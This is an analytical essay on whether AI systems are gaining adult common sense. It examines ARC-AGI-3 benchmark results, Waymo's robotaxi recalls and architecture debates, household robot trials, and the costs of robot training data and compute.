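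The optimists' best evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of abstract turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, on a like-for-like basis. This is close to the series of new tests that would settle the argument with Davis and Marcus, but it covers games rather than everyday life.

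The higher figure that many people saw, 99.9%, comes from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines both harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model keeps, so Astra loses anything it doesn't write down before the next request. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work.

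Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% are both genuine scores, but comparing them directly is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports set the two side by side, although the score for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, came from the Standard harness. Part of the difference is not due to a better model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retaining reasoning and condensing context enabled GPT-5.6 Sol to complete all six levels of one game. No leading model on the public table had passed that game's first level.

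On the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, though it scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none, higher than at low effort. On the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Retaining what it had already worked out evidently mattered more than how hard it thought about each move. It also learned quickly on that harness. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

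These results are hard to reconcile with the view in *Machines of Meaning* (2024) that a "prediction frame problem" confines learned models to their training data. Astra picked up the rules of unfamiliar games while its parameters stayed fixed. Developers can train models on games of the same general type, though, so the games may be more familiar to a model than they seem.

These games are only partial evidence about how models would handle kitchens and streets, as ARC Prize acknowledges. Their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed. More importantly, a designer chose everything on the screen, which rules out most of what could matter before the player makes a move. Critics of early AI made the same point about its successes in chess and toy worlds, where programmers knew in advance which facts could be relevant. The games also let a player press a button to see what it does,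 and nothing changes until the next move. A robot in a kitchen could injure someone if it tipped over hot oil to see what happens, and a child nearby would keep moving while it decided what to do.

The games also leave out everyday knowledge on purpose, so Astra didn't have to pick out what mattered from the millions of things it had learned about pans, neighbours and small children. Picking out what matters is what went wrong at the car wash. A kitchen is easier in one respect, because a robot there rarely has to discover the rules from nothing. Most of what it meets will be familiar, and the trouble will come from the occasional thing that isn't.

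### Scale or new methods

The dispute over the generalisation condition is largely about whether more of the same training will be enough. Latapie argues that models trained at ever larger scale will keep improving but level off short of full autonomy, because their developers assume that common sense will appear along the way. He gives no measurements to show where they would level off. He also complained that systems could solve earlier ARC puzzles by drawing on extensive training data, while people found them easy without it. Astra's efficiency in new games weakens that complaint. Latapie could answer that Astra started with far more prior knowledge than he would allow, but the 500 people also started with far more than that.

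Scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, which those who expect scale to be enough can cite as support. But the scores don't show whether the gain came from a larger network or better training. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that results can depend heavily on the software around a model, which is neither scale nor a new way of learning.

ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted, and which actions were needed and in what order, using a compact algebraic shorthand that Astra made up as it went. In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, added a model of the moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. Davis and Marcus want systems that represent entities, their properties and their persistence over time, and here a learned model produced something of the kind without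 anyone designing it. This supports the fifteen-year claim on the same-recipe reading, but the evidence comes from a game world with a handful of objects and exact rules.

An invented appliance would be a fairer test of a robot's judgement in the kitchen. Engineers could build a new kind of cooker, perhaps one whose outside gets hot only after it switches off, and give the robot a page of instructions that doesn't mention children. No model could have memorised what to do when a toddler walks in. If larger models trained the same way made steadily fewer mistakes with a series of such devices, scale would be enough, or nearly enough. If their performance levelled off well below that of ordinary adults, and that of a system with explicit reasoning about objects did not, Davis and Marcus would have the evidence that their lists of failures can't provide.

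## Driving as a test of contextual judgement

Robotaxi companies run a rough version of that experiment on public roads every day, though nobody has run it with cookers. The physical task is narrow, since a driving system only has to steer, brake and accelerate. Streets also have signs, lane markings and a written traffic code. Much of the difficulty comes from other people, who can override the code without warning. A police officer may wave cars through a red light, and a worker at roadworks may send them down the wrong side of the road.

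In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Mack Hogan describes driving on a freeway after he moved to California and seeing police cars ahead swerve across the lanes with their lights on. He had never heard of a rolling roadblock, which police use to hold traffic back while someone clears debris or a crash. Though confused, he slowed down and stayed behind them. In November 2026 a Waymo robotaxi in the same position tried to overtake the police.

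Driving is also better documented than housework. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means new software or a limit on where the cars may go. Waymo writes its own filings, so they are not neutral, but they include dates, counts and causes that are not in its publicity.

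A good driving record would be only modest evidence that a robot could cope in a kitchen, because a car has detailed maps and can often stop when a situation is unclear. A bad record would be stronger evidence that it couldn't. If a system with more than 200 million driverless miles still misjudges exceptions, a kitchen robot with far less experience probably will too.

### From sensors to a checked path

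Waymo's commercial cars don't run EMMA, its research model. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a Waymo post from December 2025, describes three connected networks. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, laser and radar readings over time and outputs the objects around the car, along with learned vectors that encode details about them. It is built to work fast in cases such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. The driving vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data, works from camera images and reasons about the scene as a whole. The world decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. Separate software then checks the path.

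Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. If the lanes beside it are clear, the encoder finds room to pass, but the vision-language model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls such signals "hints". It explains that vision-language models reason well but are too slow to control a car and have a poor sense of space.

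The checking layer tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and neither obviously forbids driving past a fire. If the vision-language model missed the flames, or the decoder gave the model's hint too little weight, the layer would probably approve the path. It can block kinds of mistake that engineers have thought of, but the learned networks still have to recognise what matters in a particular street.

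Whether Waymo's system counts as end-to-end depends on the definition. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov argues that the phrase describes a training method rather than a design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. During training, error signals pass back from the decoder to the other two networks, so each learns to produce output the decoder can use. But the system is a hybrid because it also has hand-designed stages. It produces lists of objects and road features that engineers can read and test, and a separate layer checks the decoder's output before the car acts on it.

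The networks in the car are also smaller than Waymo's largest models. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour, because the teachers are too big to run on a vehicle in real time. Another model, the Critic, reviews recorded drives and flags poor ones for retraining. This helps with mistakes that the Critic can detect, but detecting them requires some contextual judgement too.

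### The dispute over pure end-to-end driving

Tesla, by contrast, scrapped its hand-written driving code. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said at a conference in 2025 that separate modules had been easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve, a British company, has trained a single network for the whole driving task since 2017, and argues that this approach adapts more easily to new cities. Nebot and Berrio Perez agree that rules are the weak point, since engineers can spend years adding them for rare situations that people handle intuitively.

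Suppose an engineer writes the rule "after an officer signals stop, wait until the officer signals go". The rule then needs exceptions for an officer who gets back into the patrol car and leaves, an officer who was only greeting a colleague, and an ambulance coming up behind.

The best statement of the case against comes from two leaders of Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) ask how fast a car should pass a row of parked vehicles on a residential street. Going slower is safer if a child runs out, but going too slowly holds up traffic. They want this trade-off to be visible so that the public can have a say in it through regulators. They also want engineers to be able to fix a mistake at once without making the system worse elsewhere, and they call end-to-end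 models an engineering nightmare in this respect.

Both companies are talking about value judgements, which Mobileye thinks must be written down and Elluswamy thinks can't be written down properly. They could both be right. A compromise is to write down limits, such as a maximum speed outside a school, and let the network choose within them. Waymo's checking layer works roughly like this. But people with authority sometimes need drivers to break the usual limits, so a layer that enforces them strictly will be wrong in some of the cases that need judgement most.

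Mobileye's remaining argument was about reliability. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua judged from a live demonstration by Elon Musk that Tesla's system failed about once an hour. They expected each tenfold improvement to be harder than the last. Tesla now sells rides in cars with no driver, so that failure rate is out of date.

Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its "safety bar" at its operating scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, made this claim in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, adding that you can't hit refresh when a car's model hallucinates. The August post gives no figures for the comparison, so outsiders cannot check the result.

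All four companies have money at stake. Waymo has spent more than 15 years developing sensors and maps and accumulating driverless miles, and Axios points out that safety standards requiring these would favour it. Mobileye sells the kind of engineered system it recommends. Tesla's cars have no laser sensors, and optimism about its self-driving software has raised its share price. Wayve raised $1 billion in 2024 as a pioneer of the new approach. Understanding AI suspects that both sides exaggerate their differences. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", which sounds like a module.

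Tesla's record is the most relevant evidence for pure end-to-end driving. According to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), the number of autonomous Teslas registered in Texas rose from 42 in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November. Tesla also serves riders in Florida and claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since launching in Austin in mid-2025.

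This expansion is impressive, but it is weak evidence of judgement. The injury figure is Tesla's own, and the number of registered cars doesn't show how far they have driven. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that during the 2025 pilot a safety driver sat in the passenger seat and remote staff could intervene. These people may have prevented some injuries. Wayve was still preparing to commercialise its system when Understanding AI examined it in December 2025.

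### An officer hidden by traffic

The clearest failure of contextual judgement in 2026 involved a Waymo car. On 8 May it came to a junction where police were directing traffic by hand, and it stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to stop. Cross-traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* give this account, based on the recall Waymo filed in November.

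At first, the car detected the officer, classified the gesture correctly and took the right action. The trouble began when the officer disappeared from view. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo concluded that the system didn't fully keep the command in force while the officer was temporarily hidden.

The system may have lost the information that an officer had told it to stop, or it may have kept that information but treated the order as ending when the gesture was no longer visible. A longer memory would fix only the first problem. To fix the second, the system would have to learn that an order to stop lasts until someone cancels it or the officer leaves. Newly hatched chicks expect a hidden object to persist, but how long an order persists depends on a social convention.

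The obstruction also called for some caution. Even a driver who had forgotten the officer might have edged out slowly, because an obstruction that large could be hiding a vehicle.

In a mid-August post, three months after this crash, Waymo used an officer's hand signals at a collision as its example of what vision-language models are good for. The example is reasonable, because interpreting a gesture is difficult and the car had done it. But Waymo didn't start sending out its correction for the hidden officer until mid-September, and it finished on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

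Waymo says this is the only crash it has linked to the fault. The fault probably occurred more often than that, because the road is usually clear when a car moves off too early.

### Cones, closed lanes and a rolling roadblock

Waymo's cars had more trouble with closed freeway lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones and into closed lanes with active construction.

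For the Phoenix cases, Waymo told NHTSA that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which could mean that they failed to detect the signs or to interpret them correctly. For the Bay Area, it said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first would be a failure of detection or interpretation, while the second would be a bad decision by software that might have recognised the zone.

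Cones show why seeing is not enough. Adults know that a row of cones closes the whole lane, including the gaps, because someone put them there to keep cars out. A network could locate every cone to the nearest centimetre but treat each as a small obstacle, and calculate that a car fits through the gap. This mistake would produce the behaviour Waymo described, though nothing in the filing shows that Waymo's software made it.

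The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day and seven on another. Human drivers differ, so a confusing layout usually misleads only some of them, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat one another's mistakes at the same site. A weakness that seems rare across the country can therefore put several cars among roadworkers on one night.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, changed the software and resumed them on 25 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow down if the car might already be in one. Between 1 October and 6 November there were eight more incidents in closed lanes. On 6 November Waymo restricted where the cars could operate, but three more cars drove into a construction zone on 9 November. None of these 11 incidents involved a collision or an injury.

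*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a day after those three cars entered the zone, another Waymo met the rolling roadblock. It tried to pass the police cars and briefly drove on the shoulder before officers blocked that too. Hogan had never seen such a roadblock either, but he could work out that police who swerve across the road with their lights on want everyone to stay behind them. The robotaxi almost certainly detected the police cars, since it drove round them. It probably treated them as slow vehicles to overtake, which would be a failure to understand rather than to detect, although Waymo may yet find a different cause.

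California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company linked the order to recent construction zones on Highway 101. Rivers quotes a department spokesman as saying the reason was that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo soon took its cars off freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed one recall for closed lanes and another for hand signals, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Waymo already had a software remedy for the hand-signal fault, but its remedy for closed lanes so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

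The June correction may still have helped. Waymo had more cars by the autumn, and without knowing how many construction zones they passed, nobody outside the company can tell whether 11 incidents in about six weeks is a better or worse rate than 13 in April and May. But the correction evidently didn't give the cars a reliable understanding of closed lanes.

### School buses after a software fix

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's unusually detailed explanation.

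Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this method, the software could classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the road. The priority-vehicle feature had not caused this problem before the update.

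The software in the cars that had stopped detected the bus and kept track of it, but treated it as waiting to be let through, even though its stop arm was out. It then weighed one priority against another and put a sensible rule ahead of a more important one, whereas a person would have decided by thinking of the children who might be crossing.

Both sides of the end-to-end dispute can cite this case. An improvement to one part of the system had broken behaviour that used to work. Mobileye had predicted this sort of trouble for end-to-end models, but it happened in a hybrid with separate parts and a checking layer. But Waymo's engineers found the cause within weeks. The first known incident was on 22 September, and every affected car had the correction by 17 November. With a single large network, the engineers might have known only that the cars had started passing buses.

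They may have found one cause among several. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed at least five violations after Waymo had assured it of a fix. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations at issue happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. Neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published the causes, so it isn't clear whether the cars in the later violations made the same mistake or passed the buses for some other reason.

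Waymo says that none of the school-bus cases in its recall led to a collision, and its safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass buses improperly. People do this too, but usually because they haven't noticed the bus or are in a hurry, and presumably very few do it out of courtesy to the bus driver.

### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

The simplest case of a car detecting a danger but still making the wrong choice occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo came to deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Texas Public Radio links the recall to a car that floodwater washed off a road in San Antonio. Language models made much the same mistake with the impossible plans in SaliTrap.

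It is harder to say whether a crash in Santa Monica was a failure of judgement. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing what the company called minor injuries. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* notes that the crash happened within two blocks of a primary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby. The child may have been invisible until the last moment, so detecting children faster might not have been enough. A careful adult would have taken the crossing guard and the parked cars as reasons to slow down before the child appeared. Mobileye's leaders used nearly the same example in 2023, and whether the car was going too fast depends on the trade-off they wanted regulators to set.

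Waymo's cars can also be too cautious. In December 2025 a fire at a San Francisco substation cut power to more than 137,000 customers and put out traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to stop and take turns at junctions where the lights are out. Many instead stayed still and waited for remote staff to help, as they do when a situation is unclear. GSMinfo, summarising an investigation by Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more that day. The remote staff couldn't keep up, one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and people had to move about 60 cars by hand.

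Stopping to ask is often sensible, and a system that can detect its own confusion has part of what contextual judgement requires. But a driver in a blackout also has to notice that everyone else is stuck and that an ambulance is coming. Waymo's cars drive with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff still supply some of their judgement, which also matters for the fifteen-year claim. Police in Austin have learned to knock on an empty car's window to make it call for support. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that the company opened accounts for passengers aged 13 to 17 in six more cities on 2 December 2026, so more of its cars will carry people who can't be expected to take charge.

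### What a hybrid's mistakes imply for end-to-end models

Waymo's failures show that extra sensors, detailed maps and a checking layer haven't been enough, though they aren't direct evidence of what a pure end-to-end model would do, because Waymo's system is a hybrid. Laser sensors measure the distance to the officer, but they don't help the car remember the officer's order once a lorry is in the way. A pure end-to-end car would face the same problem and would have to learn the answer from its data.

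Tesla and Wayve could reply that some of these mistakes come from the hybrid design. The school-bus failure began with a priority that engineers chose. A network trained to copy careful drivers would have many examples of people waiting for school buses, and few or none of anyone driving off to get out of the bus's way. This argument is good where recordings are plentiful, but weaker for rolling roadblocks, which many drivers never meet, and for cases where traffic hides an officer for longer than the network's memory lasts. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's recent versions as reasoning over several seconds of video, but police often hold traffic for longer than that.

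Tesla's claim of zero injuries can't settle the question, because injuries are a poor test of understanding, even though they matter most to the public. Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn and the school-bus cases in its 2025 recall also caused no injuries. A car can misunderstand an officer many times before anyone gets hurt. Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, yet its cars still make mistakes that few adults would make.

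The record so far moderately favours those who doubt that learned judgement carries over. After Waymo corrected its handling of construction zones and school buses, its cars again drove into closed lanes and passed buses, much as Davis and Marcus would have predicted. On the acting reading, this is strong evidence that a leading commercial driving system did not yet have an adult's common sense in 2026. It is much weaker evidence about 2041, because some of the causes look like ordinary engineering problems and the networks in the cars are smaller than the best available. A large vision-language model would probably answer correctly if asked whether a driver should keep waiting for a hidden officer. If faster chips let such a model run in the car and influence every decision, the gap between answering and acting might narrow, though the flooded road shows that recognising a danger doesn't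 guarantee the right choice.

A fair comparison would count encounters as well as accidents, because a larger fleet can wrongly pass more school buses in total while making that mistake in a smaller share of encounters. Waymo and Tesla could publish their error rates per encounter with school buses, hand signals and closed lanes, alongside the rates for human drivers on the same roads.

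## Household robots and the cost of training

Homes have fewer markings to guide a robot than streets do. A kitchen floor has no painted lanes, and no label shows whether someone has finished with a half-full cup of tea. Even tidying up takes common sense, since a robot clearing a table has to tell a mess from a child's unfinished castle. The cost of training such a robot depends partly on how capable today's robots already are.

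### Tidying rooms the robot has never seen

The best-controlled study of robots in new homes is *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence. The researchers trained a vision-language-action model to control wheeled robots with two arms. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings of these robots doing housework in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and captioned pictures from the web.

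To find out how much the number of homes matters, the researchers fine-tuned separate versions on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version had the same earlier training on other robots' movements. Each was fine-tuned for 40,000 steps, which gave it the same number of different examples, so versions with more locations got more variety but no more data. The researchers then tested the versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were absent from the training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed. It got partial credit, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about half the marks.

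Average scores generally rose with the number of training locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model trained on recordings from the test rooms. So by about 100 homes, unfamiliar rooms were hardly a handicap on these tasks, and the remaining mistakes presumably had other causes, such as clumsy grasping. But variety of homes wasn't enough by itself. A model trained on the same 104 locations without the other training data did much worse, and so did one trained only on the test rooms.

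Leaving out only the web data made no significant difference to how well the robot did the four chores, but it made the robot significantly worse at picking up named objects of kinds missing from the robot recordings. This supports the idea that a robot can learn what things are from pictures and text, even if it has to learn its movements from robot recordings.

Black and colleagues also tested the robot in three real homes, with ten trials for each task in each room, and report that it succeeded consistently. None of the tasks required the robot to anticipate what a person would do. The model's commands went to the arms without a separate collision check, which may be acceptable for laundry but would be worrying near hot oil.

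### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, announced a larger test with stricter marking. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where robots running a model called Helix 2.5 tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes how Figure tested a humanoid robot on three household tasks. In the living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each toy. A folded towel passed only if its four corners lay within about an inch of each other. Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if anyone intervened for safety. The test used toys, towels and bedding that were not in the data Figure had used to teach the robot these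 tasks.

*Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that the robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, under blind scoring. A comparison model with the same design and task data, but no pretraining on Index, succeeded 9% of the time (8.3% according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*). Index is Figure's collection of videos of people doing chores and other work. No test task made up more than 1.90% of it, so the model seems to have learned something general about handling things from the videos.

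Almost any adult would do these jobs properly nearly every time, so an average success rate of 56% is far below the standard for the acting reading. The robot may be better at single steps than at whole jobs. If it tidied living rooms at the average rate, and its success with each of 14 toys were independent, it would handle about 96% of toys correctly, because 0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56. To tidy 99% of living rooms, it would have to fail on fewer than one toy in a thousand.

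These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have had no independent peer review. Figure warns that general humanoid robotics is still unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure had fine-tuned the model for each job elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new to the robot.

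### New jobs are harder than new rooms

Physical Intelligence has tested its models on unfamiliar jobs, and its paper *π0.7* (2026) describes the "first signs" of a model recombining skills from different tasks. For example, a new robot folded laundry although the training data contained no examples of that robot doing so.

In another test, reported in Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), a robot managed to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer in 5% of attempts without instructions and 95% with human guidance. It couldn't make toast from a single command either, and needed directions for each step. The robot seems to have had the skills, but a person who tells it to "open the drawer, put the potato in, close the drawer" has already worked out what the situation requires. Dictating steps would also be too slow when a parent needs a hot pan moved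 quickly.

Results are worse in simulation. *RoboCasa365* (2026) compares four training methods on simulated household tasks, each using human demonstrations of 300 tasks. On multi-step tasks missing from the training data, success rates ranged from 0.7% to 4.4%. These rates aren't comparable with Figure's, because the models, data and tasks all differ. Still, they are consistent with the air-fryer result, and a robot in the father's kitchen would need to handle new jobs as well as new rooms.

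Nobody outside the two companies seems to have repeated their tests in real homes. This is difficult, according to *X2Real* (2026), because laboratories have few robots and few rooms, and their equipment and procedures differ. Small changes in set-up can affect the results. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that these models are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background texture.

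### The person with the headset

Promotional videos are even weaker evidence. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting by itself. One was partly labelled, five had no statement, and Token Runner couldn't check the last.

1X openly relies on human help for NEO, its $20,000 home robot. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early trial by a journalist in which NEO took over a minute to fetch water from a fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. It nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled all these movements, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the robot's own judgement. It suggests that the robot's body is a limitation too, since the operator presumably had common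 sense.

The first NEO robots will be able to do only basic tasks on their own. For anything else, owners can book a session in which a 1X employee operates the robot remotely, and the model learns from what the employee does. 1X has initially blocked cooking. That seems wise, but early home use won't show how NEO behaves near a hot pan.

In commercial use, remote help can also make a robot look more capable than it is. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot using a Physical Intelligence model worked autonomously 92% of the time. Needing human help the other 8% of the time may be commercially acceptable for folding shirts, but readers can't tell from the figure whether the robot needed help with minor problems, such as creased sleeves, or dangerous ones, such as a customer's hand in the machine.

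### What ten million hours would cost

The main costs of training a household robot are recorded actions, computing, human correction and repeated retraining. The recordings are the hardest to price. In CNA's *How AI ‘world models’ are helping robots learn to adapt*, Wang Xiaogang, chairman of the Chinese company ACE Robotics, estimated in 2026 that models may eventually need about 10 million hours of data, roughly 100 times what his company has. The company records workers in shops and factories, using sensors they wear and cameras that follow their hands. Wang also values recordings of mistakes, such as dropped objects, because models can learn from them what failure looks like.

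Ten million hours is a round number and probably a guess, but Figure's spending gives a rough idea of the price. *Introducing Index* reports that the company paid contributors $15 million in roughly the first four months of the project. By the end of that period, it was receiving 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. If Figure had received video at that rate for all 120 days, the total would be 5.2 million hours, at about $2.90 an hour. If uploads instead grew steadily from zero, the total would be half that and the price about $5.80 an hour.

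So $6 an hour is a reasonable starting point for video of people at work. It covers only payments to contributors, and Figure also has to filter the videos, check them for fraud and discard near-duplicates. Both the price and the number of hours could easily be wrong by a factor of ten:

| Hours recorded | At $0.60 an hour | At $6 an hour | At $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $0.6 million | $6 million | $60 million |
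| 10 million | $6 million | $60 million | $600 million |
| 100 million | $60 million | $600 million | $6 billion |

Figure says it will spend over $1 billion on data and computing in 12 months, so only the last entry would seriously strain a company like this, and it could spread that cost over several years. Time isn't a serious obstacle either. By September, Index was receiving 35 minutes of video a second, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). At that rate, 10 million hours would arrive in about 200 days, though filtering would remove some of them.

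The right-hand column is probably more realistic for recordings of robots. Someone has to operate the robot for every hour it records, and the company also has to pay for the robot, the room and repairs. Video of people is much cheaper, but it lacks the commands that would make a robot's hand make the same movements.

### The robot data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and pointed out that robots have no comparable data. That is 876 million hours of reading day and night, nearly 90 times Wang's figure. Recording as many hours of robot data at $60 an hour would cost about $53 billion.

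I doubt that robots need as much data as language models did. Goldberg's figure measures the gap between existing robot data and the amount that worked for language, and nobody has shown that housework requires the same amount. Black and colleagues got useful behaviour in new homes from 400 hours of data from the right kind of robot, plus a mixture of other data. Children learn from a few thousand waking hours a year, though inborn abilities may help them. But Goldberg is right that developers can't download robot actions from the internet as they did text.

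Some researchers hope to fill the gap with simulation, where a computer can run thousands of robots at once. Goldberg accepts that this works for walking and acrobatics but doubts it will work for handling objects, because small errors in simulating friction or the way cloth bends can make a grasp fail. Learned world models may eventually do better, though a simulated kitchen would also need realistic human behavior, such as a toddler's.

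Video of people looks more promising. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues fine-tuned models on video of people in four kinds of situation that the robot data didn't cover. The video helped only when the model had already trained on robot data that was large and varied enough. Physical Intelligence explains that the network represents human and robot data quite differently after little robot pretraining, but that with more pretraining the representations overlap, and what the model learns from a human hand can affect how it moves a gripper.

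Figure took the opposite approach, starting with human video and adding robot data for each task later. It trained four models of the same size on different amounts of Index, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. 智东西 reports that the models' error in predicting movements fell steadily enough as the data increased for Figure to forecast the error of the model trained on the most data to within 0.54%. This is good evidence that more video improves prediction, but weaker evidence that it improves housework, because a small error in predicted movement can still make a robot knock over a glass, and Figure hasn't shown that the success rate improves as steadily.

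Both approaches still need robots, so video reduces the expensive part of the data bill without removing it.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. If 100,000 home robots each worked two hours a day, they would record 73 million hours a year and reach Goldberg's 876 million in 12 years. A million robots would take just over a year. An end-to-end model trained on those recordings would still count towards the fifteen-year claim, even if the first robots ran on hand-written rules.

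The difficulty is finding 100,000 households that will buy a robot before it works well. 1X is trying this with NEO. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, sees early customers as helping the robots learn. Many people won't want a stranger looking round their home through a robot's cameras, though 1X says owners can limit what it collects.

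### Computing, correction and retraining

Computing costs are highest for language models. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would exceed $1 billion by 2027. If that growth continued from $1 billion in 2027, a run in 2041 would cost about $210 trillion, nearly twice the world's current annual output. Growth will therefore have to slow long before then, and if common sense is to come from scale alone, it will have to emerge before that slowdown.

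Robot models are much smaller. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 combines a language model with 4 billion parameters and a part with 860 million that produces the movements. The cost of training a model of about this size on Wang's 10 million hours is easy to estimate. Suppose the model receives five sets of images a second, each converted to 1,000 tokens:

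Tokens: 10⁷ hours × 3,600 × 5 × 1,000 = 1.8 × 10¹⁴

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and token, so a model with 5 billion parameters needs

6 × (5 × 10⁹) × (1.8 × 10¹⁴) = 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations

A data-centre chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take 3.75 million hours to complete the training run. Renting it at an assumed $2.50 an hour would cost $9.4 million. A model 100 times larger would cost $940 million. Developers also pay for experiments and failed runs, which may cost more than the final run. Even so, Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing for Helix, according to 智东西. That would pay for more than 300 of the smaller runs or three of the larger ones.

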